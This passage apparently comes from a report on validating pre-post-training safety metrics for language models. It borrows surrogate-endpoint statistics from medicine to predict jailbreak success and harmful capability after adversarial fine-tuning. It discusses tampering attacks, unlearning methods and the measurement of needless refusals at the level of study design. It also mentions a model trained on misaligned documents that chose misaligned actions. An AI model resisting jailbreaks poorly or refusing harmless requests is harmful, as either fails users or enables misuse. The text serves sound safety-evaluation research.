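A base-model metric can predict one part of a composite well and the rest not at all. Suppose the outcomes vary by the same amount across models. Let r_xP and r_xT be the metric's correlations with the prompt and tampering results, and r_PT the correlation between those results. The metric's correlation with the weighted average is then

[w × r_xP + (1 − w) × r_xT] / √[w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)r_PT].

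Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.8 with tampering results and none with prompt results, and the two results have a correlation of −0.16 with each other, as in the experiment on the Llama models. With equal weights, the metric's correlation with the composite is 0.62, but a developer who used the metric to choose a hosted model would do no better than choosing at random. If the weight on prompts rose to 0.8 because a hosted release became more likely, the metric's correlation with the composite would fall to 0.20.

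In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the base-model biology score also predicted results after fine-tuning much better than results against prompts. Combining the two outcomes into one score would have made the biology score look like a mediocre predictor and hidden the useful finding that it worked for one outcome but not the other.

The problem is worse when some outcomes vary more across models than others. If tampering scores have four times the standard deviation of prompt scores, and the two are uncorrelated, an equally weighted average has a correlation of 0.97 with the tampering scores and 0.24 with the prompt scores. Developers could rescale the outcomes to vary equally, but then a point would no longer stand for a fixed amount of harm, and adding an unusual model to the comparison would change the weights.

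It is better to predict each outcome separately and then combine the predictions. A developer might use a test of hazardous knowledge to predict results after adversarial fine-tuning and a test of harmful completions to predict jailbreak results, then put both predictions into the expected-harm formula. This gives the single ranking needed for a decision. If the release plan changes, the developer only has to change the formula's weights and doesn't have to check the metrics again.

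Testing outcomes separately brings back the risk of false successes, which a stricter test can control. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of outcomes, so with four outcomes each correlation has to pass at 1.25% instead of 5%. The FDA guidance also describes the Holm procedure, which is less strict. It tests the strongest result at 1.25%, the next at 1.67%, then 2.5% and 5%, and stops at the first one that fails. Both methods work however the outcomes are related.

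### Usefulness and needless refusals

A broken model can get the best score if the score includes only safety outcomes. Of the eight biology methods, tamper attack resistance (TAR) has the lowest weighted average when the weight on prompts is at most about 0.94, and gradient difference has the lowest above that. Both methods left the model barely able to hold a conversation, so choosing the lowest score would not have given a usable model at any weight.

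Che and colleagues guard against this with an "unlearning score" that subtracts lost usefulness from lost biology. Let B₀ and B be the biology scores of the original and altered models, and U₀ and U their usefulness, half of which comes from a conversation test and half from two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Then

unlearning score = [(B₀ − B) − (U₀ − U)] / (B₀ − the score from guessing).

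A score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on the biology questions and has lost no usefulness. Circuit breaking gets 0.96, erasure of language memory 0.95, RMU 0.84 and TAR 0.09. The formula gives the broken models low scores, but it uses biology scores from before any attack. Erasure of language memory ranks second, yet after tampering it was the worst of the eight, with a biology score of 71%, the same as the original Llama's.

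The results change when the same formula uses the scores after the best tampering attack. RMU then leads with about 0.17, followed by PullBack & proJect with 0.14 and circuit breaking with 0.09. No method scores close to 1, so a developer planning an open release would have little reason to trust any of them.

The subtraction also treats a point of usefulness as equal to a point of biology, which nobody has justified. Mixing benefits and harms has caused confusion in medicine. Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues describe a comparison of two blood thinners, bivalirudin and heparin, in which the composite outcome included both heart attacks and major bleeding. Patients on heparin had fewer heart attacks but more bleeding, and the composite showed no significant difference. A doctor who read only the composite might think the choice of drug didn't matter.

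It seems clearer to set a minimum for usefulness and compare expected harm among the models that reach it. The minimum still needs a justification, because it affects which model is chosen. With a minimum of 6 out of 10 on the conversation test, both RMU and circuit breaking qualify, and the choice changes at a weight of 0.6. With a minimum of 7, RMU no longer qualifies because it scores 6.8. Circuit breaking is then best for weights above one-third, and PullBack & proJect is best for lower weights.

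Needless refusals should be measured separately, because an ordinary conversation test may contain nothing that would provoke a refusal. Testers can give each model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how a poison affects the body, and record how often it refuses. They shouldn't subtract the rate of compliance with harmful requests from the rate for harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything and a model that complies with everything would both score zero, though they need opposite corrections.

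The importance of needless refusals also depends on how the model is released. Customers of a hosted model have to put up with them, but people who have the weights can train them away, using much the same methods that attackers use to remove the refusals the developer wanted to keep.

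## What should be measured before the release decision is made?

Before seeing any results, a developer should choose one target outcome for each form of release still possible, then measure all of these outcomes on every candidate model. Base-model tests come early, when the developer may not yet know whether it will host the finished model, publish its weights or release nothing.

A developer can measure both Y_API(m) and Y_open(m) for the same model, whichever way it later releases it, because it can copy the model, attack one copy with prompts and retrain another. A patient in a drug trial gets only one treatment, so nobody can observe what the other would have done. *Informed decision-making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) reviews statistical methods for working around this problem, which the developer doesn't need.

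### Why the choice comes first

Choosing the outcome after seeing the results makes a metric look better than it is. If a developer checks a useless metric against four unrelated outcomes, the highest of the four correlations will average about 0.34 by chance with ten base models and 0.19 with thirty. In a real study, the developer has more than four choices, because they can also vary the attack, budget, harm score and statistic.

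The choice of statistic alone can decide whether a result looks significant. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compared a score calculated from the internal activations of 14 models with how often those models complied with 20 harmful requests. The ordinary correlation was significant at the usual 0.05 level (−0.546, p = 0.043), but the rank correlation was not (−0.423, p = 0.13). Another version of the score was not significant by either measure. The paper reports all these results, but reporting only the first would have made the evidence look much stronger.

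Medical researchers name a primary outcome in a trial's protocol. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a predefined outcome that determines the size of the trial and its conclusions. A protocol for testing a model should also fix the harmful requests, the attacker's training text and the number of tokens. A developer who leaves any of these open can change it later to get the result they want.

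### How settled the release plan is

If the developer has already decided on a hosted release, the primary outcome should be how often the finished model gives usable harmful answers to unfamiliar jailbreaks. If it has decided on an open release, the primary outcome should be the model's capability after adversarial fine-tuning at a stated budget. Someone may steal a hosted model's weights, so its developer could also collect fine-tuning results, even if there are too few to be conclusive. Manyara and colleagues encourage trial teams to do the same for further outcomes when a trial is too small to give conclusive results on them.

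A developer who hasn't decided how to release a model should name both outcomes as primary, keep them separate, and use the expected-harm weights only when choosing between models. Measuring both adds little computation compared with pretraining. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors for each of their base models, so thirty such models would take 600,000 hours. Putting each through three post-training recipes would produce 90 finished models to attack. The long biology attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran took about 34 processor-hours, so attacking all 90 would take about 3,000 hours, or about 0.5% of the pretraining time. This estimate leaves out the work of collecting the attacker's text.

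If the developer can measure only one outcome, the better choice depends on the decision. Capability after fine-tuning is the cautious choice for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to publish, because publication is irreversible. It's a poor choice for ranking models for a hosted release, because fine-tuning results hardly correlated with jailbreak results in the experiment by Che and colleagues.

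Some developers host a model first and publish the weights later. They should decide which open-weight outcome their tests need to predict before the hosted launch, because by then pretraining is finished and any weakness in the data would be expensive to correct. Months of hosted use can reveal a lot about ordinary behaviour and jailbreaks but very little about how the model would behave after others retrain it, so a period without incidents is weak evidence that publishing the weights is safe.

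A fine-tuning API can make the hosted stage more informative. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using one to rehearse an open release typically wouldn't want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Attackers would then have little reason to disguise their data. They would have access to a retrained model for a while, but the developer could still shut it down. Casper and colleagues also discuss split deployment, in which users run some of the model's layers themselves and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. Researchers don't yet know how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing layers.

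Attack methods may improve between the hosted launch and publication of the weights, so the developer should test again with the newest attacks before publishing. It should still judge the base-model metric by the attack it named at the start, because switching to the newest attack would give it another chance to pick a favourable result.

A base-model test is hardest to validate when the release decision depends on its score. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of any model that scores below a risk limit and offers the others only through an API. The published models might cause more harm because anyone can retrain them, so low risk scores would seem to lead to more harm. Incidents after release can't validate the test, because the score determined the form of release.

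The developer can avoid this by measuring both outcomes before release on every candidate, including those that miss the limit. Capability after adversarial fine-tuning should be the primary outcome, because the developer uses the limit to decide which weights are safe to publish. The developer should also withhold some test questions from the people who choose the pretraining data, who could otherwise write documents that improve the score without improving anything else.

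### What medicine asks of a substitute outcome

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for a later outcome. One failed badly in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested whether suppressing irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent deaths. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* reports that the drugs greatly reduced the irregular beats. But according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo. The investigators stopped the 1,498-patient trial early, after an average of ten months of follow-up.

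In 1989 the statistician Prentice proposed a formal definition. A surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, lists. Applied to a change in pretraining data, they are:

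1. The change improves the target outcome.
2. The change improves the base-model metric.
3. The metric and the outcome correlate.
4. Among models with the same score on the metric, the change makes no further difference to the outcome.

If x is the metric, y the outcome and z the pretraining data, the fourth condition amounts to

E[y | x, z] = E[y | x],

where E[y | x] is the average outcome of models with score x. Once we know the score, knowing the data shouldn't improve the prediction. The model that Tice and colleagues pretrained on misaligned examples seems to break this condition, because it scored worse than the ordinary one as a base model but better after post-training. The data evidently mattered in some way that the score missed, unless the difference was chance.

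*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". In a small study, however, the fourth condition is too easy to pass. Researchers usually accept it when the remaining effect of the treatment isn't statistically significant, and with six models hardly any effect is. The conditions also don't prove causation. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that they ignore factors that influence both the surrogate and the outcome.

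### Why correlation within a group is not enough

A measurement can predict which patients will do well without predicting which treatments will help. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from breast cancer. Some patients who have drug treatment before surgery have no cancer left by the time of the operation, which doctors call a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response later relapsed or died at less than half the rate of those without one (hazard ratio 0.44). But when researchers compared treatments across the trials, a treatment's effect on complete responses explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death.

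Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why this can happen, and all of them could affect base models.

The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the heart drugs presumably did. Similarly, extra pretraining documents could change how a model responds to post-training without changing its base-model score.

A company's general level of care may influence both measurements. A company that cleans its pretraining data carefully probably also takes care over post-training. Its models would have good base-model scores and resist jailbreaks, even if the cleaning did nothing to prevent jailbreaks.

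People may also act on the surrogate. After surgery, doctors may give stronger treatment to patients without a complete response, which can even out the results. Similarly, if a developer gives extra safety training to the base models that score worst, the finished models may all end up equally safe. The metric would then not correlate with the outcome, even if it had correctly identified the risky models. Buyse and colleagues consider this the most important of the three reasons.

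So researchers need to show that changes in the surrogate track changes in the outcome across many treatments. For base models, the treatments are changes to pretraining. Suppose a study has several groups of models, each with its own size and architecture, and each containing a control model with unchanged data. Let Δx be the difference between a changed model's score and its control's, and let Δy be the same difference in the outcome. Then the quantity to report is

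R² = [the correlation between Δx and Δy across all changes]².

If every model has the same control score, subtracting it does not change the correlation. The subtraction helps when a study combines groups of models, because it removes differences in general ability between the groups.

Some surrogates pass this test. In eight trials of a drug treatment for another group of breast cancer patients, the effect on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival (95% confidence interval 67% to 100%). That analysis excluded one trial with outlying results. Using this surrogate could shorten a trial from about 13 years to six.

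A surrogate measure can stop predicting outcomes when treatment changes. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until the disease progressed once predicted a drug's effect on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials, but a later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing choice of effective treatments after progression may weaken such relationships. Post-training methods also change quickly, so a developer would have to recheck a base-model metric after adopting a substantially different method.

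Weir and Taylor describe a ranking of evidence for surrogates that would suit base-model metrics too. The lowest level is a plausible mechanism, the next is a correlation across patients, and the highest is randomised trials showing that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. Regulators don't always insist on the highest level. In a survey of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved on surrogates, 61% of approvals had no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival.

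### How to run the study

The unit of analysis in such a study is the base model. Testing each model on thousands of prompts measures it more precisely but doesn't add another example of a change in pretraining. The requests that a base model completes harmfully may well be the same ones that later draw harmful responses from the finished model. But that correlation across requests doesn't show that changing the pretraining data to lower the base model's rate of harmful completions will also lower the finished model's rate.

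Researchers would first pretrain base models on data that differ in known ways, including some differences introduced in graded amounts. They would score every base model and hide the scores from the people doing the post-training. They would then post-train each base model with the same few recipes, for instance one based on imitation, one that adds reinforcement learning for correct answers, and one that also rewards safe behaviour. Finally, they would test copies of every finished model as the form of release requires.

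| Form of release | Tests on each finished model | Outcome to compare with the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Jailbreaks that post-training didn't cover, and realistic tasks with no attacker | Share of usable harmful answers, and average harm in ordinary use |
| Hosted with a fine-tuning API | The same, plus training on examples that pass the host's screening | Harmful answers after permitted fine-tuning |
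| Open weights | Adversarial fine-tuning at several budgets, followed by prompts, and a range of harmless fine-tuning tasks | Capability after the attack, and average harm after harmless fine-tuning |

The researchers should calculate the correlation separately for each recipe. If a metric's correlation with the outcome is 0.7 after imitation and 0.1 after reinforcement learning, the average of 0.4 is inaccurate for both.

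Using several recipes doesn't multiply the sample. Ten base models and four recipes produce 40 finished models but still only ten base-model scores. If k finished models come from each base model, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of finished models with the same base, then roughly

effective number of models = total number / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.8, the 40 finished models are worth about 12.

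### How many base models it takes

Fisher's method gives a confidence interval for a correlation r measured on n base models. It first converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3) and converts both ends back. A correlation of 0.6 gives z = 0.693. With ten models, the margin is 0.741, so z runs from −0.048 to 1.434 and r from −0.05 to 0.89. The table gives the interval for other numbers of models, with the cost of pretraining at Tice and colleagues' 20,000 hours per model and an assumed $2 an hour.

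| Base models | 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.6 | Cost of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.85 to 0.99 | $160,000 |
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 | $400,000 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 | $1.2 million |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 | $4 million |

With ten models, a correlation of 0.6 could come from a useless metric or an excellent one. With thirty, it would rule out a useless metric but still leave a wide range. Counting 40 finished models from ten base models as independent would give an interval of 0.35 to 0.77, which is far too narrow.

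The interval's required width depends on what the metric is for. IQWiG, the German agency that assesses medical treatments, treats a surrogate as highly reliable only if the lower end of the interval is at least 0.85. A metric with a measured correlation of 0.95 would need 15 base models to meet that standard, one with 0.9 would need 86, and one with 0.6 could not meet it with any number of models.

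A weaker metric could still help a developer choose pretraining data. If scores and outcomes follow normal distributions, a developer using a metric with a correlation of 0.6 would pick the safer of two random models about 70% of the time. That is better than guessing, but not good enough to replace tests on the finished model. Similarly, the FDA accepts complete response as a measure for accelerated approval of breast cancer drugs, but requires evidence of long-term benefit before full approval.

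Weir and Taylor also describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in a surrogate that reliably predicts any improvement in the outcome. Suppose each point gained on a base-model metric predicts a gain of half a point on the outcome, with a 95% prediction margin of eight points either way. The metric would have to improve by more than 16 points before the developer could be confident that the finished model was any safer.

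Existing pretraining studies are too small for any of this. Sam and colleagues compared four base models. O'Brien and colleagues released six base models with different filtering, but these came from only four pretraining runs. Tice and colleagues had eleven versions, but six of them branched off late in training from other runs in the set, when documents were added. Their ordinary model also started from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered checkpoint, so pooling the two studies would count one pretraining run twice. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* compared only two model families, which is too few to test a trend because a straight line fits any two points.

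The spread of scores matters as well as the number of models. O'Brien and colleagues tested four filtered models that scored within three points of one another on the biology questions with hidden options, and far below the unfiltered model. Any correlation across those five would depend almost entirely on the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model with a much lighter filter, which removed under 1% of pretraining documents. A series of models with intermediate levels of filtering would better test whether outcomes change in step with the metric.

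### Cheaper ways to get more base models

Small models are the obvious way to save money. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 of them, using 25 datasets, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. When they compared pairs of datasets, the one that was better for a 150-million-parameter model was also better for a billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. By the usual estimate, training one of Tice and colleagues' models takes as much compute as training about 38 of the billion-parameter models.

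Magnusson and colleagues measured general knowledge and reasoning, so their 80% figure may not apply to safety. Even among ordinary benchmarks, some were predictable with very little compute and others were hardly predictable at all. Small models are probably best suited to knowledge tests, since they struggle with long agent tasks and disguised jailbreaks.

Magnusson and colleagues also found that the probability small models assigned to the right answer was often a better guide than the share of questions they answered correctly. A safety test could record how probable a harmful continuation is rather than count how often it appears. Repeated training runs are also useful because scores of billion-parameter models trained on the same data varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. A one-point difference between two datasets could easily reverse on a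 second run.

Researchers could avoid the cost of pretraining by using public checkpoints. They could give the 25 largest DataDecide models, one for each dataset, identical post-training and then attack them. If the 25 models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.80. The true interval would be wider because many of the datasets are filtered or mixed versions of one another. The datasets also differ mainly in quality and subject matter, so the models may not vary much on a safety metric.

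Checkpoints from different companies are less useful because they differ in data, training method and design all at once. Altered copies of the same model also add little. For example, the 14 models in the activation study included a Gemma model and a version of it with the refusals removed.

Midtraining variants save the most compute for big models. Researchers pretrain one model, then make copies that differ only in the last stretch of training. In Tice and colleagues' setup, midtraining used 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, so thirty variants would take about 55,000 processor-hours on top of the shared pretraining, instead of 600,000 for thirty full training runs. Their shortest variants used a billion extra tokens, or about 36 processor-hours each.

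Changes made late in training may not have the same effects as changes made early. Tice and colleagues found that documents added late changed base-model scores the most, but the pattern after post-training was less clear. With aligned documents, the finished model chose the misaligned action 13% of the time when the documents ran throughout pretraining and 15% when they came only in the final billion tokens. With misaligned documents, timing determined whether the finished model was better or worse than the ordinary one. A metric that works on midtraining variants could therefore fail on models changed earlier in training.

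The variants also inherit any peculiarity of the model they branch from. Five pretrained models with six variants each would be more convincing than one model with thirty, but would require four more pretraining runs. A developer could use these variants to discard metrics that clearly don't work, then pay for full pretraining runs to test the one or two that remain.
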